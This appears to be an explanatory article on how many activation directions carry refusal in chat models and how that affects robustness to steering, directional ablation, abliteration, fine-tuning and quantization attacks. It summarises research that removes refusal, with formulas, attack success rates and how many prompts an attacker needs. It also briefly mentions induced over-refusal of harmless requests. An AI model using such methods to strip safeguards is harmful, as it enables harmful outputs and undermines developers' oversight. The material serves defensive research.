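# Dimensionality of aligned behavior and its robustness to attack

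## Background: refusal as a direction, and four ways to damage it

The dimensionality of an aligned behavior is the number of independent directions in a language model's internal activations that carry the behavior. An aligned behavior is one that a developer has trained into a model for safety. The example researchers know best is refusal, as when a chat model declines to help with a crime. In 2024, researchers reported that they could suppress refusal in each of 13 chat models by deleting a single direction. Refusal in those models was easy to remove and also seemed to be concentrated in very few directions. Researchers still dispute whether the concentration explains why it was easy to remove. The answer matters in practice because developers could in principle train a model so that more directions carry the same behavior.

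### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all current chat models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and pass that list through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and the 70B version has 80, where "B" means billions of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The list at a given layer and token position is called an *activation*. It is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis for each number in the list.

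Each layer has two parts. In the account that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give of the standard design, attention mostly moves information between token positions, while the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each position separately. Neither part overwrites the activation $x$. Each computes an update and adds it:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = \tilde{x} + \text{MLP}(\tilde{x})$$

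The formula leaves out the activations of earlier tokens, which attention also depends on. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into probabilities for the next token.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the *residual stream*. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. What one layer adds stays in the stream until another layer cancels it, so an early signal can affect every later layer. The individual entries in the list have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. It therefore makes more sense to look for refusal in a *direction* than in a single entry. A direction is a vector $r$ of length one that may mix all the entries, and the dot product $r^{\mathsf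 T}x$ measures how far an activation $x$ extends along it.

### Where refusal comes from

After its first round of training on large amounts of text, a model only continues text and does not refuse anything. Developers then train it further to make it a chat assistant, and this includes safety training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) describes one part of safety training, in which the model learns to imitate refusals to harmful prompts. Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimization, which both push the model toward answers that people preferred in comparisons.

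All of this changes the same weights that produce the model's other behavior. A company may put separate filters around a model it hosts, but refusal itself comes from the weights, so someone who downloads them can alter it.

### Finding the direction and changing it

The usual way to find a refusal direction is the *difference in means*. A researcher runs the model on a set of $n$ harmful prompts and a set of $m$ harmless ones, records the activation at a chosen layer and token position, averages each set, and subtracts:

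$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{harmful}} x \; - \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{harmless}} x, \qquad r = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The vector $v$ runs from the harmless average to the harmful one. Dividing it by its length gives the refusal direction $r$.

Two operations use $r$. *Steering* adds a multiple of it to the activation, with a strength $\alpha$ that may be positive (toward refusal) or negative (away from it):

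$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

*Directional ablation* removes whatever part of the activation lies along $r$:

$$x' = x - r\,r^{\mathsf T}x$$

A toy model with two-dimensional activations shows the difference. Suppose two harmful prompts give the activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two harmless ones give (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so $v$ = (3, 4), which has length 5, and $r$ = (0.6, 0.8). Along $r$ the harmful average measures 7.8 and the harmless average 2.8. Now take a new harmful prompt with the activation (5, 5), and one of the harmless prompts again:

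| Prompt | Activation | Along $r$ | After steering with $\alpha = -5$ | Along $r$ | After ablation | Along $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (5, 5) | 7 | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Harmless | (3, 1) | 2.6 | (0, −3) | −2.4 | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 |

Steering shifts every activation by the same amount. It lowers the harmful prompt's component along $r$ to 2, close to the usual value for harmless prompts, but it also lowers the harmless prompt's component to −2.4, a value no ordinary prompt would have. Ablation subtracts 7 from the harmful prompt's component and only 2.6 from the harmless prompt's. Neither operation changes the part of the activation at right angles to $r$, and most of the argument about dimension depends on what, if anything, that part contributes to refusal.

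### The experiment that raised the question

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied these operations to 13 open-weight chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model they computed a difference in means at every layer and at several token positions just before the reply, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They then used separate prompts to pick the one vector that worked best, which had to suppress refusal when deleted, produce refusal when added, and change little on harmless prompts. They left out the last fifth of the layers because a direction found there might only block the words that open a refusal.

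The main test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. One measure searched the replies for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the other used Llama Guard 2, a classifier that Meta trained to detect harmful content, to label them safe or unsafe. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the requests. Ablating $r$ at every layer and token position reduced refusals and led to harmful answers in all 13 models. Adding $v$ at a single layer increased refusals on 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. For example, when asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous.

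For Llama-3 8B the paper sets the two operations beside ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples. The loss columns give the model's average error in predicting text, where lower is better:

| Change to Llama-3 8B | Replies with a refusal phrase | Replies judged safe | Loss on general text | Loss on its own harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 97% | 2.348 | 0.195 |
| Directional ablation | 1% | 15% | 2.362 | 0.213 |
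| Subtracting $v$ | 1% | 16% | 2.469 | 0.441 |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 8% | 2.382 | 0.273 |

Ablation and subtraction remove refusal equally well, but subtraction does more harm to everything else, as expected from the toy example. Fine-tuning removed refusal at least as completely, without requiring anyone to find a direction first. So refusal's low dimension may make it easy to remove in one particular way, but may not be the reason it can be removed at all.

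The ablated model could still repeat a refusal sentence when the researchers asked it to, so ablation had not simply removed its ability to produce the words. They also found that in four models the same direction separated harmful from harmless prompts before any safety training. This suggests that safety training connects refusal to a distinction the model had already learned, which would help explain why refusal is so concentrated.

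Results varied more on a second benchmark, HarmBench, where Arditi and colleagues instead deleted the direction from the weights, which is mathematically equivalent to ablation. They measured the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that the model answered, as judged by HarmBench's own classifier. For Qwen 7B, the rate was 79.2% with the model's default system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) and 74.8% without it. For Llama-2 7B, it was 22.6% with the prompt and 79.9% without, and for Llama-2 70B, 4.4% with and 62.9% without. Llama-2's default prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, but giving this prompt to the edited Qwen 7B barely lowered its rate, to 75.5%. The Llama-2 models therefore still had some way to produce refusals after the direction was removed.

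The experiment shows that each model has at least one direction whose removal greatly reduces refusal, which is a weaker claim than the title's "single direction" may suggest. Arditi and colleagues present the result as an existence proof. They say that their method of extracting the direction is probably not the best, and that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction can steer refusal without fully capturing how a model represents it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions that share a large component.

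A more important gap for robustness is that nobody had measured how many directions each of the 13 models used, and all of them were vulnerable to the same treatment. An experiment can show that dimension affects robustness only if dimension varies.

### Four kinds of damage

Steering and ablation are not the only ways to damage a trained behavior. The evidence on dimension covers four kinds of damage, which differ in what they change and who can cause them.

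*Steering* changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Like ablation at run time, it requires control over the running model, which in practice means having a copy of the weights or controlling the server.

*Abliteration* edits a model's weights to remove refusal without fine-tuning, usually by deleting one or more directions. It requires access to the weights and produces a modified model that other people can download and run. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with deliberately weakened safety training on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, between January 2024 and March 2026. The count includes fine-tuned models as well as abliterated ones, and it relies on classifications by GPT-5 that no human checked.

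A *fine-tuning attack* is further training that removes a safety behavior. Attackers don't always need the model's weights, since some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online interface. Stanford HAI (2024) warned that this brings the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that users can also weaken refusal unintentionally by training on common, harmless datasets, though to a lesser extent than in deliberate attacks.

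*Quantization* stores a model's weights or activations with fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, which adds a small rounding error to every number. Anyone who runs the model can do it, nearly always to save memory. It is therefore usually not an attack, and any loss of refusals is an accident that the operator may not notice. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, compressed the activations that a model stores for earlier tokens to 4 bits. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its general ability to predict text hardly changed. But in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), a compressed Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than the original.

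Jailbreak prompts are a separate subject because they get around refusal by wording alone, without access to a model's internals. They may still act on the same direction. Arditi and colleagues studied one nonsense string that defeats refusal in Qwen 1.8B and found that appending it to a harmful request strongly suppressed the activation along $r$.

### The hypothesis

The claim to test is that a behavior carried by few directions is easier to remove than one carried by many. Labunets states a version of this claim for ablation. If all harmful prompts shift the activation in nearly the same way, deleting one vector cancels the shift for all of them. Otherwise, part of the shift remains and the model can still refuse. In the toy example, ablating $r$ leaves the harmful prompt with a component of length 1 at right angles to $r$. If that component also triggers refusal in later layers, ablating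 $r$ would not be enough to prevent it.

Spreading refusal over more directions should protect it against the removal of a single direction, almost as a matter of geometry. The main doubt is whether an attacker could simply delete more directions. The benefit is less clear in the other cases. Fine-tuning changes weights, not activations, and gradient descent, which adjusts the weights, can follow whatever route the training data favors, so the number of directions in activation space might hardly matter. Rounding error from quantization affects all directions at once, so the strength of the refusal signal relative to the error could matter more than the number of directions that share it. However, Xu and colleagues argue that refusal is vulnerable to quantization precisely because it occupies so small a part of the space.

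## How dimension is measured and why it might affect robustness

The hypothesis compares behaviors that use few directions with behaviors that use many, so testing it requires a way to count directions. Researchers use several methods, and their results for the same model can differ widely. Some methods describe how activations are laid out, some depend on what happens when part of the activations is deleted, and others use the weights. For robustness, a useful count predicts how much an attacker has to damage, but the counts that are easiest to compute were not designed for that purpose.

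### Counts from the activations

Measurements of dimension usually start with a matrix that has one row per harmful prompt. Labunets computes each row by taking the activation for that prompt and subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts. The *singular value decomposition* of the matrix gives a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the data lies along them. Each direction has a singular value $\sigma$, and $\sigma^2$ is the sum of the squared components of all the rows along that direction. If every harmful prompt shifted the activation by exactly the same vector, only one singular value would be nonzero.

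The *rank* of the matrix is the number of nonzero singular values. Rank is of little use for real activations because a trace of noise makes every singular value nonzero. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) gives the example of a matrix with singular values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. It has full rank, although nearly all of its magnitude lies along the first few singular directions.

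*Stable rank* avoids this problem by comparing all the directions with the strongest one:

$$\operatorname{sr}(A) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \sigma_3^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The stable rank of a matrix lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and it equals the ordinary rank when all the nonzero singular values are the same. In Ipsen and Saibaba's example, it never exceeds 4/3. Unlike ordinary rank, stable rank is a continuous function of the matrix, so *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) describes it as more suitable for numerical work.

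Another option is to count the *principal components* needed to account for a fixed share of the variance. These are also perpendicular directions in order of strength. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) set the share at 80% in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*.

Two invented matrices show how the counts differ. In both, the squared singular values add up to 100. For simplicity, the last column applies the 80% rule directly to these values.

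| Squared singular values | Rank | Stable rank | Components needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 5, 5 | 3 | 100/90 ≈ 1.11 | 1 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 4 | 100/25 = 4 | 4 |

The two matrices have nearly the same rank. But by stable rank and the 80% rule, the matrix with one large value is close to one-dimensional and the other is not. The 80% rule depends on its cutoff, and at 95% the matrix with one large value needs two components.

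Stable rank has weaknesses too. It is 2 for squared singular values of (50, 50), but also for one value of 50 followed by fifty values of 1, where the 80% rule gives 31. Removing part of a matrix can also raise its stable rank, as Ipsen and Saibaba show for deleted columns. For example, removing the strongest direction from (90, 5, 5) leaves (5, 5), which raises the stable rank from about 1.1 to 2. Someone who measured refusal again after an attack might wrongly conclude that it had become harder to remove.

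The dimension count may also change from one layer to the next. Layers multiply activations by weights, and Ipsen and Saibaba show that multiplying by an invertible matrix can raise stable rank to its maximum or lower it to its minimum. If a layer shrank the strongest direction by a factor of about 4.2 and left the others alone, (90, 5, 5) would become (5, 5, 5), and the stable rank would rise from 1.11 to 3. Labunets proves that the change cannot exceed a factor of $\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the most that the matrix stretches any vector divided by the least. In this example, the stable rank rises by a factor of about 2.7, well below the limit of 18.

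### Centering, and what variance misses

A count also depends on which average the researcher subtracts first. Suppose four harmful prompts, measured from the harmless average, have the rows (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1). The squared singular values are 400, 2 and 2, and the stable rank is 1.01. The dominant direction is (1, 0, 0), which is the refusal direction.

Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average row first, which here is (10, 0, 0). The squared singular values are then 2 and 2, so the stable rank is 2. This subtraction removes the refusal direction from the data and leaves only the differences among harmful prompts. Labunets computes stable rank without this extra step and uses the fully centered matrix to study how harmful prompts differ. A reported dimension means little unless the reader knows whether the matrix was fully centered.

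Even with the right centering, the variance a feature explains doesn't measure its causal effect. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to output two yes/no features of its input, one simple and one complicated. It got both right on new data, and its final step read both from the same hidden layer in the same way. Yet the simple feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in that layer, and the complicated one for only about 5%. A plot of the leading principal components showed clear clusters for the simple feature and almost nothing for the complicated one.

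This is partly because networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first take up more of the variance. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the complicated feature first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the original experiments, warns that many standard analyses, most explicitly principal component analysis, prioritize high-variance features.

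Measuring dimension by variance can undercount or overcount the directions involved in refusal. Later layers may depend on a direction that holds 5% of the variance, and a direction with a large share may have nothing to do with refusing. Maskey and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) needed more components to reach 80% of the variance than refusal of harmful requests did. But the harmless requests came from several tasks, such as translation and sentiment analysis, and the study also found that differences between tasks dominated the middle layers. Some of the extra components may therefore encode the task.

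### Counts from removal

A more direct method is to delete directions until the behavior fails. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, did this with Qwen models. Winninger trained a classifier to tell harmful from harmless activations, then chose the directions along which the classifier's output changed fastest. This selects directions by sensitivity instead of variance, but it measures the classifier's sensitivity, not the language model's.

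Winninger also tried directions from three other methods: the difference in means, a search by gradient descent for directions that control refusal, and a method that groups harmful prompts by topic and computes a difference in means for each group. For Qwen3 8B, the attack success rates on HarmBench, with language models as judges, were:

| Source of the directions | None deleted | 1 deleted | 3 deleted | 5 deleted |
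|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0% | 7% | n/a | n/a |
| Gradient search | 0% | 23% | 28% | 34% |
| Topic groups | 0% | 2% | 22% | 37% |
| Winninger's classifier | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |

If refusal counts as failing once the model answers half of the harmful requests, Winninger's method needs to remove at most three directions, while the two other methods that supply several directions need to remove more than five. A count by removal is therefore an upper limit, since a better method may need fewer deletions. Winninger's edit also removed the leading direction entirely but each later one only in part, to protect the model's other abilities.

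Such experiments need a control, because deleting any direction might do some harm. Winninger deleted up to 10 random directions from Qwen3 8B and 14B, and the refusal rates did not change. In the smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, random deletions raised the attack success rate from 22% to 45%, so part of the apparent loss of refusal in a model that small may be general damage.

Adding directions gives a different count of refusal directions from deleting them. When Winninger added the leading direction to Qwen3 8B's activations, the model refused harmless requests. The next direction had this effect on some prompts but soon turned the output into nonsense, and the remaining three did little or nothing. By this test the model has one clear refusal direction, even though deleting one direction is not enough to stop it refusing.

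The measured dimension also depends on what counts as failure. If the test is whether a linear classifier can still tell harmful from harmless activations, the dimension is always one, no matter how widely training has spread refusal. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when both classes have the same average, and removing the direction of the difference between the averages makes them equal. In the toy example, the averages (5, 6) and (2, 2) both become (0.32, −0.24). *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) states the same limit for the LEACE method, which never removes more than one direction for a yes/no concept (after a rescaling that equalizes the variance in all directions).

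A nonlinear classifier can succeed where a linear one fails, because two classes may have the same average but vary differently around it. *MANCE* (2026) removes up to two more directions to deal with the largest of these differences, but some nonlinear information remains. The later layers of a transformer are nonlinear, so a linear classifier's failure does not show that the model can no longer refuse.

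Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, use "dimension" in another sense. They looked for *cones*, which are sets of directions formed by mixing a few perpendicular directions with nonnegative weights. Every direction in the cone has to control refusal by itself, and they found such cones with up to five dimensions. An attacker can suppress refusal by deleting any one of the directions in a five-dimensional cone, so its dimension is one by the removal test, and the higher count is not a sign of robustness.

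### Counts in the weights

Fine-tuning and quantization change a model's weights, whose dimensions must be counted separately from those of its activations. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) subtract the weights of a base model from those of its aligned version and take the singular value decomposition of each matrix of differences. The leading directions are those in which alignment training changed the weights most, though, as with activations, a large change is not necessarily important.

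In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead count the weight directions to which safe behavior is sensitive, and relate this count to the one for activations. If a layer multiplies its input $v$ by a $d \times d$ matrix $W$, the gradient for $W$ from one training example is $\delta v^{\mathsf T}$, where $\delta$ is the error signal at the layer's output. When the error signals stay within $r$ directions but the inputs vary freely, the gradients can span up to $r \times d$ of the $d^2$ dimensions of $W$.

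With $d = 4096$ and $r = 1$, that is up to 4,096 of about 16.8 million dimensions. A behavior that occupies one direction in the activations can therefore occupy thousands in the weights, though still a tiny share of the total.

### Dimension and component spread

Neither kind of count shows how many parts of the network produce the behavior. Suppose that 100 attention heads each add 0.1 times the refusal direction $r$ to the residual stream, for a total of $10r$. A matrix with each head's contribution as a row has rank 1, because all the rows point the same way. Switching off one head would hardly affect refusal, because $9.9r$ would remain, but deleting $r$ would remove the contributions of all 100 heads.

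Conversely, one attention head can write to several directions, so switching off that head removes them all. *Component spread*, the number of neurons, heads or layers that carry a behavior, protects against damage to components. Dimension matters when the damage is to directions instead.

Maskey and colleagues cite studies that traced the refusal direction to particular attention heads and neurons, and their own analysis of Llama-3.1-8B suggests that refusal depends on many heads in late layers. Refusal could still be low-dimensional, because all of those heads could write to nearly the same direction.

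### A simple model of damage

Why should the number of directions matter at all? A standard approximation gives a partial answer. Let $\Delta$ be a change to $n$ numbers inside a model, either the entries of an activation or the weights, and let $L(\Delta)$ be the resulting loss of the behavior. Without a change there is no loss, so $L(0) = 0$. If training has already brought the behavior to its best, no small change can improve it, so the slope at zero is also zero. The first term left in the Taylor expansion is the quadratic one:

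$$L(\Delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\mathsf T} F \Delta$$

Here $F$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Springer and colleagues apply the formula to weights and build on it a theory of how fine-tuning drifts toward sensitive directions. Their loss is the average drop in the log-probability the model assigns to ideal answers.

The matrix $F$ has $n$ perpendicular eigenvectors, and each has an eigenvalue $\lambda_i \geq 0$ that measures how sensitive the behavior is to changes in that direction. If $c_i$ is the component of $\Delta$ along eigenvector $i$, then

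$$L(\Delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lambda_1 c_1^2 + \lambda_2 c_2^2 + \dots + \lambda_n c_n^2\right)$$

Now suppose the change has length $\eta$ and points in a random direction. The squares $c_i^2$ add up to $\eta^2$, and since no direction is special, each of them averages $\eta^2/n$. The average loss is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2n}\left(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n\right) = \frac{\eta^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)}{2n}$$

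where $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$, the trace, is the sum of the eigenvalues. An attacker who knows $F$ would instead put the entire change along the most sensitive direction, which gives the worst case:

$$L_{\max} \approx \frac{\eta^2 \lambda_{\max}}{2}$$

For a numerical example, take $n = 4096$, the number of entries in an activation of Llama-3.1-8B, with a trace of 8 and a change of length 1:

| Sensitive directions | Average loss from a random change | Loss from the worst change |
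|---|---|---|
| One, with $\lambda = 8$ | 0.001 | 4 |
| Eight, with $\lambda = 1$ each | 0.001 | 0.5 |

Spreading the sensitivity over eight directions instead of one makes the worst change one-eighth as harmful but does not alter the average harm from a random change. It also makes the harm from random changes more predictable, reducing the standard deviation from about 1.4 times the average to half the average.

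The worst change does 4,096 times as much damage as an average random one in the concentrated case and 512 times as much in the spread-out case. In general, this ratio is $n$ divided by $\mathrm{Tr}(F)/\lambda_{\max}$, which Ipsen and Saibaba call the *intrinsic dimension* of $F$. They also show that if $F = A^{\mathsf T}A$ for some matrix $A$, the intrinsic dimension of $F$ equals the stable rank of $A$. This is a good reason to use stable rank to predict robustness, provided that $A$ describes how strongly the behavior responds to changes. Labunets's stable rank comes from a matrix of activations, which may have a different stable rank.

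The benefit also depends on keeping the trace fixed. If training left the original direction at $\lambda = 8$ and added seven more with the same value, the damage from the worst change would still be 4, and the average damage from a random change would be eight times as large as before. In this model, adding directions helps only if the behavior relies less on each of them.

Spreading across many directions could even make random error larger relative to the signal. Ipsen and Saibaba describe a result in which noise in a layer's input, for an input of a given size, produces a relative output error with a lower bound proportional to the stable rank of the layer's weights. A layer with one strong direction can amplify a signal along that direction while most of the noise falls in other directions, whereas a layer that amplifies many directions equally amplifies signal and noise alike. This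 matters for quantization, where the error resembles noise more than an attack.

An attacker can also make a bigger change. With eight equal directions, a change $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ times as long brings the loss back to 4. But the approximation is reliable only for small changes, and deleting a direction can be a large change. Refusal also works partly like a switch, so a model that is slightly less inclined to refuse may still refuse every time. The result then depends on how later layers combine the directions.

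### Three ways directions can combine

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort the connections between a model's components into three logical types, which they call OR, AND and ADDER gates. The same logic can apply to directions. Suppose that five of them carry refusal:

| Type | When the model refuses | Deletions needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
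| OR | Any one direction is active | Five |
| AND | All five directions are active | One |
| ADDER, with a threshold | Their strengths add up to enough | Depends on the strengths |

Extra directions act as backups if any one of them can trigger refusal (the OR case), but they make refusal more fragile if all of them are required (the AND case), because disabling any one of them then prevents refusal.

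In the ADDER case, suppose a model has five directions, each with a strength of 2, and refuses when their total is at least 5. The total starts at 10. Deleting two directions leaves 6, so the model still refuses, but deleting a third leaves 4, and the model stops refusing. If the strengths were instead 8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the total would still be 10, but deleting only the strongest direction would leave 2, and the model would stop refusing.

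Steering along a single direction can weaken refusal more than deleting that direction can. Deletion only reduces the direction's strength to zero, but an attacker who subtracts 6 along one of the five equal directions takes its strength from 2 to −4 and the total from 10 to 4. Refusal then fails, even though the other four directions are intact.

These counts assume that the attacker deletes the five directions one at a time. Suppose every harmful prompt has a strength of 2 on all five. Then every prompt shifts the activation by the same vector, (2, 2, 2, 2, 2), which defines a single direction. Deleting that direction sets all five strengths to zero at once, however later layers combine them. The attacker would find it immediately by computing the difference in means.

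Five directions offer protection only if prompts use them in different mixtures and the layers that process them are nonlinear. For a prompt with strengths (10, 0, 0, 0, 0), deleting the shared direction leaves (8, −2, −2, −2, −2). If the next layer adds these values, the total is 0 and refusal fails. If it ignores negative values, as many artificial neurons roughly do, the total is 8 and the model refuses. Measuring the differences between prompts requires an activation matrix with a row for every prompt, because the stable rank of a single prompt's activation is always 1.

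It is hard to establish which type of gate fits refusal. Chen and colleagues prove that the usual test, disabling parts of a working model and looking for a change, can't fully identify OR gates. If any one of five directions is enough to produce the behavior, deleting one has no visible effect, so a researcher who tests them one at a time may conclude that none matters. The opposite test starts from a run in which the behavior is absent and restores one part at a time. It finds OR gates but can miss parts of AND gates. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on language models, OR gates typically connected backup paths for the same function, and AND gates connected paths with different functions that were all necessary.

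The effects of different refusal directions seem mostly to add up. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that two perpendicular directions need not be separate mechanisms, because deleting one also weakened the other in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that do not affect each other in this way, and called them *representationally independent*. As they deleted more of these directions from Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate kept rising. With four deleted, it passed the rate from deleting the ordinary difference-in-means direction, and further deletions added less.

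In Winninger's results for Qwen3 8B, the attack success rate also rises with each step. But deleting only the later directions, without the leading one, was much less effective, so the directions do not contribute equally. A smooth rise is also weak evidence that refusal fails gradually, because this rate is an average over prompts. If each prompt had its own threshold, the average could rise smoothly even if refusal failed suddenly on every prompt.

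### Deleting the whole subspace

An attacker who knows that refusal uses $k$ directions can delete them all. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the refusal subspace, the operation is

$$x' = x - V V^{\mathsf T} x$$

This works for all three types, as long as $V$ contains every direction that matters. Deleting five directions from an activation with 4,096 entries removes about 0.1% of its dimensions.

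Finding the subspace takes more data than finding one direction, but perhaps not much more. Ipsen and Saibaba show that, for normally distributed data, the number of samples that suffices to estimate the pattern of variation to a given accuracy grows in proportion to the intrinsic dimension. Finding eight equal directions would then take about eight times as many prompts as finding one. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful prompts to find their direction, so this attacker might need about a thousand.

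Damage to the model's other abilities could limit the attack. In the quadratic model, those abilities have their own sensitivity matrix. If the refusal directions hardly matter to anything else, an attacker can delete all of them without harming the model much, and spreading refusal over more directions only creates extra work. Spreading offers lasting protection only if some of the directions also serve abilities that the attacker wants to keep. Labunets accordingly expects attacks on several directions to work only if they leave the model's performance intact and the directions carry over to new prompts, but did not test any such attacks.

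An attacker can also choose directions that do less damage to the model's other behavior. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting the ordinary difference-in-means direction lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model avoids common falsehoods, from 55.8 to 47.8, while deleting the optimized direction lowered it only to 51.4. Across seven models, the drop was 40% smaller on average with the optimized directions.

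Some evidence suggests that safety and useful abilities share directions in the weights. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on math problems mixed with harmful examples. They then tried to remove the harmful part of what the models had learned by deleting the component of each weight change along the leading directions of alignment training. Harmfulness fell, but so did math ability, and math ability fell faster than when they deleted random directions. The experiment tested a defense against fine-tuning, so it is only indirect evidence about attacks that delete refusal from the activations.

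Winninger measured more directly how much deletion damages a model's abilities, using MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Qwen3 8B kept its score even after several deletions, while the attack success rate climbed to 73%. Qwen3 14B lost some of its score, and with five directions deleted it still answered only 19% of harmful requests. A defender would hope for this pattern, but Winninger could not explain the drop and suspects it may come from a limitation of the method.

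## How many directions refusal and other trained behaviors use

Published counts of the directions refusal uses range from one to five or more, and some counts for other behaviors are higher. Much of the variation comes from differences in how researchers count directions, because few have applied the same measure to more than one behavior.

### What safety fine-tuning changes

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how safety fine-tuning changes a model's activations. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (Llama 3 8B in their abstract), a chat model that already had safety training, to refuse jailbreak prompts. The average harmfulness of its replies to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05 on StrongREJECT's scale of 0 to 1.

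At each layer, Pan and colleagues recorded the activation $x$ before training and found the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ for which $Wx + b$ best predicted the activation after training. If training had changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$. The singular value decomposition of $W - I$ therefore gives the directions in the original activations that produced the largest changes. They counted how many of these directions they needed to reach a chosen share of the squared singular values, similar to the 80% rule.

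The count leaves out $b$, which holds any shift common to all the prompts. Like full centering, this omission can hide a direction that every harmful prompt shares. The count may also miss features the model learned before the extra training, so it describes what that training added rather than refusal as a whole.

With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the number of directions was 1 throughout the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. With direct preference optimization, it kept rising through the last layer. By this measure, the training method can change a behavior's dimension, but a higher count is not yet evidence of greater robustness.

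The researchers then traced which words in the prompts activated each direction, and how much each direction at layer 14 contributed to the dominant one at layer 25:

| Direction at layer 14 | Typical trigger words | Contribution to the dominant direction at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| First | "divisive", "ideologies" | 0.517 |
| Second | "imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | −0.108 |
| Fifth | "ChatGPT" | 0.094 |
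| Sixth | "happy", "help", "imagine" | 0.086 |

The first direction responds to harmful subjects, while the others respond to the framing of particular jailbreaks, such as a fictional setting, a role-play or a demand that the reply begin with "Sure". Deleting the sixth direction removed the model's refusal of the PAIR family of jailbreaks but not of other families. Deleting the dominant direction at layer 25 removed all the refusal behavior the model had learned.

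The smaller directions therefore feed into the dominant one rather than serving as backups for it. When Pan and colleagues suppressed most of the smaller directions and kept the dominant one, refusal also fell, so in this case the extra directions gave an attacker more places to interfere.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions that control refusal, whether or not training had changed them. Their search for a single direction starts with a random vector $r$ and leaves the model's weights alone. It measures three errors:

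- With $r$ deleted, how improbable does the model find an answer to a harmful request?
- With $r$ added, how improbable does it find a refusal of a harmless request?
- With $r$ deleted, how far do its predictions on harmless requests move from normal?

The loss is a weighted sum of the three. Gradient descent changes $r$ slightly to reduce the loss, rescales it to length one and repeats.

A cone extends this to several perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$. It contains every direction of the form

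$$r = s_1 b_1 + s_2 b_2 + \dots + s_N b_N, \qquad s_i \geq 0$$

With two vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane. The weights cannot be negative because subtracting one refusal direction from another could cancel the effect. At each step, the search averages the loss over random mixtures and adds the average loss of the vectors $b_i$ themselves, which lie at the edges of the cone, where control tends to fail first. After the gradient step, it makes the vectors perpendicular again.

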